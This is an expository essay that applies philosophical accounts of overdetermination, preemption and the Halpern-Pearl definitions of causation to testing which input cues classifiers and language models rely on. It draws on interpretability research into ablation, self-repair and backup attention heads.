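A tester who records only the label will find the two models identical. In both, the label is overdetermined: it stays the same when one cue is removed, and neither label is favored when both are. The log-odds differ between the models. Under the additive rule, each cue contributes 3 whether or not the other is present, so removing either one lowers the log-odds by 3. Under the either-cue rule, the log-odds change only when both cues are removed. Recording the log-odds when A alone is removed therefore reveals reliance on A in the additive model, but not in the either-cue model.

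The probability is a less reliable guide than the log-odds because, near 1, it changes little when the log-odds change. In the additive model, removing the second cue lowers the probability ten times as much as removing the first.

Lewis describes a similar case in which one neuron fires if either of two others stimulates it, and fires more strongly if both do. He finds it hard to say whether the stronger firing is a different event from the weaker one, and thinks the answer depends on vague standards. A tester can at least decide in advance how large a change will count as a difference.

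That decision is hard because finer measurement brings back the problem of the hound. In a large network, even deleting a comma may shift the log-odds slightly, so a tester who counts every shift will conclude that the model relies on everything. A threshold can exclude the comma, but it may also exclude real cues, such as the ten copies over which the linear model spread its weight.

### Why overdetermination needs no coincidence

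Schaffer argues that a single big rock can overdetermine the breaking of a window. If the rock flies north into the window, its eastern and western halves arrive together, and each half could have broken the glass without the other. He is replying to Jaegwon Kim, who argued that overdetermination would take either a conspiracy or an extraordinary coincidence. Kim's argument suggests that testers could safely ignore overdetermination, since two separate rocks rarely hit a window at the same moment.

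Mackie's example was a hammer that flattens a chestnut. A lighter blow would also have flattened it, so part of the hammer's head could have been missing without changing the result. Schaffer, following Mackie, calls this *quantitative overdetermination*, meaning that the cause has separate parts that are each enough for the effect. Engineers do something similar on purpose when they support a roof with ten columns although any five would hold it. The roof would stay up if up to five columns were removed.

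The two halves of the hammer come down together because physical forces hold them together, not by coincidence. Schaffer argues more generally that overdetermination will be common wherever some regularity links the causes. Cues in a dataset are often linked in this way. Waterbirds live near water, and a writer who gives an applicant a woman's name will usually call her "she". Once a model treats each of two linked cues as enough, its output will be overdetermined on most inputs that contain either cue.

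The strength of the link determines how much a single-cue edit can reveal. Suppose that a model follows the either-cue rule, and that B is also present in a fraction $q$ of the inputs that contain A and absent from the others. Removing A lowers the log-odds by 3 when B is absent and by nothing when B is present. The average drop is

$$3(1 - q)$$

If B appears in a tenth of all inputs, independently of A, the average drop is 2.7, which the tester will almost certainly notice. If B accompanies A 95 percent of the time, the average drop is 0.15. If B always accompanies A, the drop is zero in every input. The correlation that makes the cues redundant in the data also removes the inputs that would reveal the model's reliance on A.

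Redundancy within a single cue can also hide a model's reliance on it. Suppose that half of the water behind a bird is enough for the model to label it "waterbird". Covering either the left or the right half of the water then doesn't change the label. A tester who covers one small patch at a time could find no effect for any patch and conclude that the water doesn't matter, even though covering all of it would change the label. The result of a single-cue edit therefore depends on how the tester divides the input into cues.

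### Redundant causes inside networks

*Ablation* means switching off parts of a neural network one at a time. Researchers do this by replacing a part's activity with zero, its average value, or its value on another input. Mueller expects this method to systematically miss overdetermining causes.

He considers simultaneous redundant causes rare in the everyday world but very common in networks. All the neurons in a layer act at once on what comes after them, and some are likely to have similar effects. He also cites evidence that researchers can remove parts of a trained network, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without much loss of performance. This evidence is indirect, because a network could also do without parts that had never done anything.

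Mueller illustrates the problem with a neuron that predicts country names and receives input from two others, one that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms. On a narrow set of texts, the two input neurons may have nearly the same effect, and ablating either one may then change little because the other keeps the country neuron active. A more varied set could separate their effects by including texts that mention geography but not politics. By the formula, the same remedy should work for cues, because more varied inputs lower $q$.

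Mueller argues that the causes a search misses may not be a random sample, which weakens the case for accepting a few misses to keep the search manageable. If networks encode certain kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, the search will repeatedly miss those kinds. Single-cue edits are likely to have the same bias. A text can express a person's gender through a name, pronouns, titles and mentions of relatives, so these edits are more likely to miss a model's use of gender than its use of something the text mentions once.

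Another objection is that a rock either breaks a window or doesn't, whereas networks work with continuous quantities, so even a partial cause should have a measurable effect. Mueller replies that each effect can still be very small. Either of two neurons alone may bring a third close to the level that produces the behaviour, and the two together may raise it only slightly further. Ablating one then removes only that slight increase. Researchers also commonly keep only the parts whose effects exceed some threshold, which turns the continuous measurements into yes-or-no results.

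Overdetermination is also hard to find. Ablating parts in combination can reveal it, but a network has too many combinations to test them all, and null results from ablating each part alone don't show which combinations to test first.

Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although others had shown that it was possible. Researchers have since reported structures that act like logic gates in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Mueller also cautions that effects inside a network often simply add up. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often models add their evidence and how often the output levels off. If a model adds its evidence, a tester can learn a great deal from single-cue edits by recording log-odds instead of labels. The tester will have to edit several cues at once if the output levels off.

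## Preemption: when one cue decides and another would take over

In a standard philosophical example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a window just before Billy's arrives, and Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. People who disagree about who broke the window when both rocks hit at once usually agree that in this case Suzy, not Billy, broke it.

As in overdetermination, the window still breaks if either throw is removed alone. Billy's rock breaks it if Suzy doesn't throw, and if Billy doesn't throw, Suzy's rock breaks it as it did when both threw.

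A model can treat two cues this way. Suppose a classifier scores job applications by the applicant's name and uses pronouns only when there is no name. When both are present, the name decides the score and the pronouns are a backup cue. Deleting the name gives a null result even though the name produced the score, because the pronouns take over. Deleting the pronouns also gives a null result. That second result is accurate for applications with names, where the classifier doesn't use the pronouns, but it will mislead anyone who extends it to applications without names.

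### Early preemption, late preemption and trumping

The kinds of preemption differ in what stops the backup. In *early preemption*, something stops the backup before the effect occurs. For example, Billy sees Suzy throw her rock at the window, so he doesn't throw his. Lewis's original theory handles this case with a chain of dependent events. Once Billy has decided not to throw, the window's breaking depends on the flight of Suzy's rock, which depends on her throw. The counterpart in software is a program that searches an application for a name and searches for pronouns only if it finds none.

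In *late preemption*, only the effect itself stops the backup. Both rocks are in the air, and Billy's stays close behind Suzy's throughout its flight. The breaking therefore never depends on her rock, and Lewis's chain of dependence never reaches the breaking. *Varieties of redundant causation* ranks such cases among the hardest for any attempt to reduce causation to something simpler. A classifier would behave like this if it read a text word by word and stopped as soon as its log-odds reached 3 in either direction. A name in the opening line would stop it, although a pronoun in the fourth line would otherwise have done the same. The order of the cues matters, so moving the pronoun to the front would make it the deciding cue.

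Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) added another kind, in which nothing stops either process. In its example, a law of magic makes the first spell cast each day take effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn the prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that Merlin's spell caused this and Morgana's did not, because the law gives force only to the first spell. A network would have this structure if it carried the evidence from both cues to its last layer, where the name's evidence overrode the pronoun's.

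Philosophers dispute whether trumping is preemption. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, finds little reason to think it is. On the contrastive view that he and Schaffer share, a causal claim compares what happened with some alternative. The choice of alternative matters a great deal here, because the prince would still have become a frog if Merlin had cast no spell, but would have become a goat if Merlin had cast a spell for a goat.

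Lewis used trumping to support his later theory of causation as influence, since changing Merlin's spell changes what happens at midnight but changing Morgana's does not. Noordhof (2001) argues that these cases led Lewis to a mistaken theory. Even if the theory fails as a definition of causation, it gives testers a reason to reverse cues as well as delete them.

### A gated rule for the two-cue classifier

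A gated rule makes this exact. Let the classifier follow A if A is present and B otherwise:

$$L = 3\,\bigl(A + (1 - |A|)\,B\bigr)$$

The factor $1 - |A|$ is 0 whenever A is present, in either direction, so B has no effect. When A is absent, the factor is 1 and B has its full effect. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those of the either-cue rule.

| Input | Gated rule | Either-cue rule |
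|---|---|---|
| Both cues present (+1, +1) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| A removed (0, +1) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| B removed (+1, 0) | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Both removed (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A reversed (−1, +1) | 0.047 | 0.5 |
| B reversed (+1, −1) | 0.953 | 0.5 |

Every removal, including the joint removal, gives the same result under both rules, so a tester can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination by removals alone, however precisely they measure the output. The tester can distinguish them with conflict edits, because when A and B disagree, the either-cue rule leaves the model undecided, while the gated rule gives A's answer.

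When the tester reverses only A, a probability of 0.047 means that A overrides B, and 0.5 means that the two balance. A probability of 0.953 is ambiguous because the model may ignore A or keep it as a backup for B, and the tester has to remove B to find out which.

But a model may still use the cue that loses a conflict. In a third rule, $L$ is 3 times $2A + B$, with the sum again cut off at −1 and +1. This rule gives the same probability as the gated rule for every input in the table, but it has no gate, and B always adds its evidence to the sum. A wins conflicts because its evidence counts twice as much as B's. The table therefore cannot show whether a model has a gate. It also cannot show whether a gated model works by early preemption or by trumping, since both could produce the same outputs. Answering either question requires looking inside the model.

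Until a tester knows which description is right, the principle of presumption proposed in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) offers a default. It counts a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Dyrkolbotn prefers to say that both women contributed, rather than that Julie's dose preempted Jane's. Bob would have died without Jane's half, but nothing in the story keeps her poison from working.

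Dyrkolbotn also shows that some formal theories treat Jane inconsistently. Halpern's most recent definition does not count her as a cause if Julie could have given nothing. It does count her if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, even though both women act the same way in both cases. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on options Julie never took.

Applied to models, his principle means that a null result for B doesn't show that B is idle, because a cue that contributed surplus evidence would give the same result.

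### Homing pigeons and magnets

Researchers who study animals have met the same difficulty. William Keeton, a biologist at Cornell University, studied how homing pigeons find their way. *One hundred years of excellence* recounts his discovery that they can still get home under overcast skies, when they cannot see the sun. He also found that birds carrying small bar magnets were much worse than other birds at choosing the homeward direction, and reported that the magnets disturbed pigeons under overcast skies but not in sunshine.

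If that is right, pigeons take their direction from the sun when it is visible and use the earth's magnetic field as a backup. An experimenter who attached magnets to them only on sunny days would have concluded that pigeons don't use magnetism.

The sunny-day result might show more than a null result from removing a cue would. If the magnet gives the bird a false direction that conflicts with the sun, and the bird still flies home undisturbed, then the sun overrides the magnetic cue, as A overrides B under the gated rule. But if the magnet only scrambles the field, it effectively removes the magnetic cue, and the result would fit overdetermination equally well.

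The pigeons are safer as an illustration than as an established case, because a later reanalysis of Keeton's experiments questioned his findings and put the magnetic effect itself in doubt. Work on natural changes in the earth's field has also given mixed results. *Investigating the impact of weak geomagnetic fluctuations on pigeon races* found that stronger fluctuations did not slow racing pigeons, but Keeton and others had recorded the direction in which a released bird vanished from view, not its speed. A bird that sets off in the wrong direction can correct itself later, so the null result for speed is compatible with some use of magnetism, especially if the racing birds had other cues to guide them.

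Removing several cues together is more informative than removing one. In *Distant Landmarks Used for Navigation by Homing Pigeons*, researchers released birds from a plane above thick fog that hid the ground. The birds navigated accurately when they could see distant landmarks, but not when they couldn't. If they could have used a magnetic map to work out their position, it should have taken over when no landmarks were visible, so the researchers read the result as evidence against such a map under those conditions. The result doesn't rule out a magnetic compass, since a bird could sense which way is north without knowing where it is.

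### Backup heads in language models

Researchers can look for preemption inside a language model by switching off its components. A model such as GPT-2 small uses a series of layers to predict the next word. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of neurons called an *MLP*, which processes the result. Each component adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next word.

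This design lets researchers measure a component's *direct effect*, which is what its own output adds to the score of a given word. They can also measure its *total effect*, which is how much the score changes when they ablate the component and let everything after it respond. If the score falls by less than the direct effect, later parts of the network have made up some of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

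*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described an early example in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few attention heads, called *name movers*, copy the right name to the output. Other heads, called *backup name movers*, do not normally do this but start to when the researchers knock out the name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the substitution works. In the intact model, the logit of the right name was on average 2.57 higher than that of the wrong one. Ablating the three name movers reduced this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Preventing the backups from responding when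 the name movers were ablated lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

They also tested whether a search could find the backups without knowing them in advance. For each head, they compared the effect of ablating it before and after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much that effect had grown. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time. The ranking failed when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output. The best of the standard attribution methods they applied to the intact model scored about 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A ranking by co-activation, which looks for heads that are active together, reached 93 percent without removing the name movers, but ablating the heads it chose reproduced the effect of losing the known backups much less closely. Gong and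 colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical when each is measured alone in the intact model. Until the deciding cue is removed, an idle backup cue likewise looks like one that the model ignores.

Self-repair also occurs in larger models and on other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. In some examples, a later attention layer sharply increased its contribution. Late MLP layers, which normally push down the score of the model's top answer, did so less after the ablation. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored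 about 70 percent of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues found backup components in a model trained without *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout was one early guess at why models develop these backups, but it can't be the general explanation.

Self-repair also follows interventions much smaller than ablating a whole layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models and measured the results on ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The amount varied greatly from word to word, and it sometimes exceeded the direct effect of the missing head, which raised the score of the right word. On average, the repair was incomplete.

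### Does the backup component wait?

In the story of Suzy and Billy, Billy's rock does nothing to the window but would have broken it completely on its own. The backup name movers don't exactly meet either condition, because they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and the margin still fell when they took over. Gong and colleagues call these heads dormant, but their measurements show fairly low activity, not zero. Rushing and Nanda add that the heads also move names in more general text, so they don't exist only as backups.

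Still, something like early preemption may be part of the explanation. Rushing and Nanda discuss a hypothesis on which each layer receives a draft of the answer and refines it. Several heads might then be able to move a name, and the earliest would do so and leave a signal that the name had been moved. Without that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would move the name instead, much as Billy would throw if he saw that Suzy hadn't. They support this by showing that the backup heads begin to move names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. But the hypothesis doesn't explain everything, since some heads with basic functions, such as attending to the previous word, seem to have no substitutes.

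Other cases of self-repair involve no substitute. Suppose an early component adds 1 to the score of a word, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. A researcher who expected a fall of 1 would measure 0.7 of self-repair, although no other component had started to support the word. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the name task to two heads that lower the score of the model's current prediction in this way. The backup name movers use a different mechanism.

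Even simple arithmetic can imitate a backup. Before the model computes its scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Ablating a head often makes the total smaller, and then every remaining contribution counts for more. Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. For a head whose output no later component uses, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a word's logit:

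$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the word's logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 percent change in the divisor hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they stress that the figure is rough.

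However, rescaling explains only a small part of the backup name movers' growth. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors fixed, the backups kept about 80 percent of that growth.

Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that much of the compensation happens before any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just added. This happened in ordinary use, on nearly every word. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank roughly in proportion. In some cases, when they removed the output entirely, the next layer pushed in the same direction as the missing output.

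Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, set out to distinguish a backup component that switches on only when the main component has nearly failed from one that responds to any weakening of it. Removing the main component completely can't distinguish them, because they may differ only when it is partly weakened. Suppose a backup contributes 0 when the main component is at full strength and 3 when it is gone. The backup might stay at 0 until the main component has nearly failed, or its contribution might rise steadily and be 1.5 at half strength.

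Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They set these neurons to values between those for the true and the false statement, and measured how much later units supported the verdict at each setting. A straight line fitted the responses well. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these gave more support, or less opposition, as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation at two held-out settings, depending on the model.

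They conclude that what looks like self-repair is a standing response that the ablation merely exposes. The same pattern held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task. This is good evidence against a switch in these cases. However, the main experiments covered only one kind of question with a one-word answer, and the researchers chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsity. Earlier results also count against a switch. McGrath and colleagues illustrated self-repair with a toy rule that works like a gate, but found that the effects in their model were approximately linear. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' contribution grew gradually as they removed more name movers.

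"Preemption" is therefore a loose label for most self-repair, and "partial compensation" would be more accurate. "Preemption" fits better if the effect is the model's choice of word instead of the exact score, because "Mary" usually still scores higher than "John" without the name movers, just as the window still breaks without Suzy. But a backup that was already contributing is more like Jane, whose half dose was already in Bob's body, than like Billy.

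McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an output is the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the parts that compensate after an ablation. Suzy's case suggests that these are answers to different questions. She broke the window, and Billy's readiness to break it explains only why stopping her would not have saved it. Similarly, the components that contributed to the intact model's answer caused that answer, even if different components cause the answer after an ablation.

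### Backup components and backup cues

A backup component is part of the network, while a backup cue is part of the input, and a model can have one without the other. In the sentence about the drink, the model has backup components but no backup cue, because the name movers and their backups all depend on the word "Mary". If a tester deletes that word, self-repair cannot restore it, because none of the heads can copy a word that is no longer in the input.

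A model can also have backup cues without self-repair. For example, a network could compute the either-cue rule in a single neuron that receives both cues. Removing one cue would then leave the output unchanged, but ablating the neuron would destroy the model's ability to use either. Because self-repair and backup cues can each occur without the other, evidence of self-repair is not evidence that a model has backup cues.

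The two also matter in different circumstances. Self-repair mainly misleads researchers who study the network's parts, because nobody ablates heads in ordinary use. Ablation can also put the network into states that no input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a mere by-product of this. Cues, however, are often missing from ordinary inputs. When an application has no pronouns or a bird has no water behind it, a backup cue decides the answer without any intervention by a researcher.

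Compensation between components also affects cue edits, but it doesn't make them misleading in the same way. Suppose a cue activates a component that adds 1 to the log-odds, and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the cue lowers the log-odds by 0.3. This understates the early component's effect, but it correctly measures how much the cue affects the answer, because the subtraction is part of how the model uses the cue.

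## Testing a cue's effect with the other cues held absent

A backup cue can hide another cue's effect only while it is in the input. With B removed, the probability is 0.953 when A is present and 0.5 when A is absent. This holds under both the either-cue rule and the gated rule, which follows A and uses B only when A is missing. The same comparison with B present showed no effect. Theorists of causation repair the simple test in much the same way, by asking whether the effect depends on the suspected cause under a *contingency*, a specified setting of the other variables. For example, if Billy had not thrown his rock, the window would have broken with Suzy's throw and survived without it. Theorists disagree mostly about which contingencies to allow.

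### Structural equations

Contingencies are easiest to state in a *causal model*, which consists of variables and equations. A *structural equation* gives the value of one variable in terms of the others that influence it. Let A and B be 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the log-odds favour the answer and 0 otherwise. The either-cue rule and the rule that needs both cues then become

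$$Y = \max(A, B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = \min(A, B)$$

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the same two equations for a forest fire. In one scenario, either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other both are needed.

The equals sign works in one direction only. Changing A can change Y, but forcing Y to some value has no effect on A. To represent an intervention on a variable, one deletes its equation, puts a constant in its place and solves the remaining equations. Halpern considers only models without feedback, so there is always exactly one solution. The statement "if A and B were both set to 0, Y would be 0" looks like this:

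$$[A \leftarrow 0,\; B \leftarrow 0]\,(Y = 0)$$

A tester can check what the classifier would do without the two cues by running it on an input that lacks them. In history or law, a claim about what would have happened is a conjecture about something that never did.

### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of causation in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions have the same three clauses. A candidate, which may be one variable's value or several, is a cause of an effect if:

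1. The candidate and the effect both actually occurred.
2. Under some permitted contingency, changing the candidate prevents the effect.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

The third clause excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The versions differ only in how they state the second clause.

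| Version | Settings allowed for the other variables | Further condition | Verdict on the either-cue rule with both cues present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any values | With the candidate unchanged, the effect still occurs under the contingency, even if any of the variables outside the contingency are put back to their actual values | A is a cause and so is B |
| 2005 | Any values | As in 2001, and the effect also still occurs if only part of the contingency is in place | A is a cause and so is B |
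| 2015 | Only their actual values | None | A and B together are the cause, and each is part of it |

For the 2001 and 2005 versions, the contingency that makes A a cause is the absence of B:

$$[A \leftarrow 0,\; B \leftarrow 0]\,(Y = 0) \qquad\qquad [A \leftarrow 1,\; B \leftarrow 0]\,(Y = 1)$$

The 2015 version rules this out, because B was actually present. With B held at 1, removing A does not change the answer, so A is not a cause by itself. The pair meets all three clauses, because removing both cues changes the answer and removing only one does not. Schaffer's individualists would side with the earlier versions and his collectivists with the 2015 version. Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to *parts* of causes in the 2015 version.

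Halpern sees merit in each verdict. Calling each cue a cause matches ordinary speech. But under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each cue also counts as a cause when the model needs both, so these versions don't distinguish between two quite different rules. The 2015 version does, because each cue is a cause by itself only when the model needs both.

The extra condition from 2005 deals with a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't fire. A third man loads his own gun and shoots a prisoner dead. Under the contingency that the second man fires and the third doesn't, the prisoner's death depends on the first man's loading. The 2001 version therefore counts the loading as a cause of the death, even though that gun was never fired. The 2005 version also requires the loading to be enough to bring about the death when only part of the contingency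 is in place. If neither the second man nor the third fires, the prisoner survives despite the loading, so the 2005 version doesn't count it as a cause.

A test that both adds and removes cues can find an effect that a cue did not have on the original input. Suppose a model gives its answer if it finds either C, or A and B together, and the input contains A and C but not B. A tester who inserts B and deletes C will find that A now decides the answer. That is true of the edited input, but A had no effect on the original answer because B was missing.

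### Freezing the backup

If the only variables are Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the window, the equation for the window is the same as for the either-cue rule. No version of the definition can then tell Suzy from Billy. The model needs two more variables, one for each rock's hit:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The window breaks if either rock hits.

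Suzy and Billy both throw, but only Suzy's rock hits. The 2015 version lets us hold the variable for Billy's rock at its actual value, "did not hit". The window then doesn't break if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the window without it, whichever variables we hold at their actual values.

The earlier versions reach the same conclusion in more steps. They count Suzy's throw as a cause because the breaking depends on it if Billy doesn't throw. Billy's throw doesn't count, even though the breaking depends on it if Suzy doesn't throw. His throw must still be enough to break the window when other variables are returned to their actual values, and one of those values is that his rock did not hit. With that value restored and Suzy's throw absent, the window doesn't break.

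The gated classifier has a counterpart to Billy's hit. Let G be the evidence from B that gets past the gate:

$$G = (1 - |A|)\,B, \qquad L = 3(A + G)$$

With both cues present, G is 0. Removing A while holding G at 0 lowers the log-odds from 3 to 0 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.5, which shows that A produced the answer.

Someone who edits only the input cannot delete A while keeping G fixed, because the classifier recomputes G from the edited text. Deleting A raises G to 1 and restores the log-odds to 3. The tester can either delete B as well or intervene inside the network, recording G on the original input and forcing it to keep that value while the network processes the edited one. Gong and colleagues did something similar with attention heads when they stopped the backup name movers from responding to the loss of the name movers, but they had already located the backups. A tester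 can likewise freeze G only after locating the gate.

When A is missing, deleting B and freezing G both lower the probability to 0.5, but they test different things. Freezing G leaves B, the backup cue, in the text and prevents the network from switching to it. Deleting B changes the input itself, as if Billy had stayed at home, and can't show whether the network was already using B when A was present or uses it only when A is missing.

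Reversing a cue recovers some of this information without examining the network's internals. Clause 2 requires only that some change to the candidate prevents the effect, so whether a cue counts as a cause depends on the values it can take. If A and B can also be −1, then under the either-cue rule the model favors neither answer when one cue is reversed. Each cue then counts as a cause by itself in every version, including the 2015 version. Under the gated rule, reversing A changes the answer but reversing B does not, so the 2015 version counts only A as a cause.

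Even then, the 2015 version can miss a cue that adds surplus evidence. Halpern gives the example of two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river and kill the fish. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kilograms are enough, the two together are the cause. But if it takes 80, only the larger polluter is a cause, and the smaller one is not even part of a cause. The earlier versions count the smaller company as a cause if the larger one could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, but not if its only alternative was to dump nothing. As with Jane and Julie, the result depends on an option that nobody took. Halpern notes, though, that courts would typically want to hold both companies responsible.

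### Actual use and potential use

Contingent dependence requires only that a cue matters under some setting of the others. Unlike the Halpern-Pearl definitions, it has no clause that excludes a preempted backup such as Billy. Under the gated rule, B matters when A is absent, so the model depends contingently on B as well as on A. The same is true of any idle backup that would affect the output if the main cue were absent.

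Contingent dependence thus measures *potential use*, the cues a model would use in some circumstances, rather than *actual use*, the cues that produced a given output. Under the gated rule, the model potentially uses both cues but actually uses A when both are present.

Whether actual or potential use matters depends on why someone is asking. An applicant who wants to know why a classifier gave her a low score is asking about actual use. If the classifier relied only on her name, an explanation that also blames the pronouns is wrong. An employer who wants to know whether the classifier ever uses gender is asking about potential use, so the pronouns matter even if they had no effect on this applicant's score.

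Removing several cues together is a good way to find out which cues a model can use. It is much weaker evidence of which cues the model does use when all of them are present, because it shows how the model behaves after losing the cue that had determined its output.

### Reliance on one input and over many

Whether a model actually used a cue is always a question about a particular input. Halpern similarly distinguishes *actual causality* ("David's smoking caused his cancer") from *type causality* ("smoking causes cancer"). "The classifier relies on pronouns" can be a claim of either kind, and it can be true of a population of applications but false of the one being tested.

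Suppose a gated classifier scores applications that all contain pronouns, and a fraction $r$ of them lack a name. Deleting the pronouns lowers the log-odds by 3 in those applications and by nothing in the rest, so the average drop is $3r$, or 0.3 if a tenth of the applications lack a name. Most applicants could then truthfully be told that pronouns had no effect on their score. If the pronouns instead contributed 0.3 to every score, the average drop would also be 0.3, but that statement would be false for every applicant. The average could even be zero for a cue that affects every score, if it raised half of the scores and lowered the other half by the same amount.

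Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for research on the internals of language models. Switching off a component and measuring the average change over a set of prompts supports a claim about that average, but does not establish what the model would have done on a particular prompt. They regard claims about single prompts as stronger claims that need stronger evidence, and think they remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

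Editing the input works better, at least if the model always gives the same output for the same text. The tester can keep the result for each application instead of reporting only the mean, and can sort the results by which other cues were present. In the example, the tester would see a drop of 3 in applications where the name was missing and no drop in the others. The tester still can't be sure that the edit changed only the pronouns.

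### How many other changes it takes

The definitions so far give a yes or no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the 2001 definition into a measure of degree. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the effect depends on the candidate. The *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}$$

and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner is decisive as it stands, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one more switch would change the winner. Each voter's degree is then 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote it is 1/501. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people allocate responsibility.

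Under the either-cue rule, each cue has a degree of 1/2, since removing the other one makes it decisive. If there are ten cues and any one of them is enough, each has a degree of 1/10.

For a graded output, the measure depends on the threshold for counting the effect as lost. In the earlier linear model, which spreads log-odds of 3 evenly over ten copies of a cue, removing one copy lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.937, removing two lowers it to 0.917, and removing three lowers it to 0.891. If the effect counts as lost once the probability has fallen by more than five percentage points, each copy becomes decisive after two others have been removed, so its degree is 1/3. With a threshold of one percentage point, each copy is decisive from the start and has a degree of 1.

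Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers use the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults. If each of three components has a degree of 1/3 for some outcome, the system can lose any two and still produce it. Likewise, a test of a cue with a degree of 1/3 will give a null result if it removes fewer than three cues.

The degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed to make a cause decisive, not on how strong the cause is. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a companion example to *Responsibility and Blame* in which one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If the first voter must cast all eight votes together, the second is not a cause of the victory. If the first may split them four and four, that single change makes the second decisive, so the second has a degree of 1/2. The degree would still be 1/2 if the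 second voter had one vote and the first had a thousand. Likewise, a faint cue and a strong one can have the same degree.

The degree of responsibility also depends on which variables the model includes. In the model with throws only, Suzy has a degree of 1/2, because her throw is decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. In the model that also includes hits, she has a degree of 1, because whether the target breaks depends on her throw when Billy's rock is held at its actual value of not hitting. Chockler and Halpern are uneasy about this, since it requires imagining that an accurate throw misses an intact bottle (the target in their version). If the modeller excludes that setting as unreasonable, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. For the gated rule, a tester who edits only inputs would assign 1/2 to both A and B, while one who could hold the gate fixed would assign 1 to A and 0 to B.

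Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect an action to have, given what the agent knows. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, one with a live bullet and nine with blanks, and none knows who has the live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

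The same averaging works over a population of inputs. Take the either-cue rule, and let B be present in a fraction $q$ of the inputs that contain A. A's degree is 1/2 in those inputs and 1 in the others, so the average is

$$\frac{q}{2} + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

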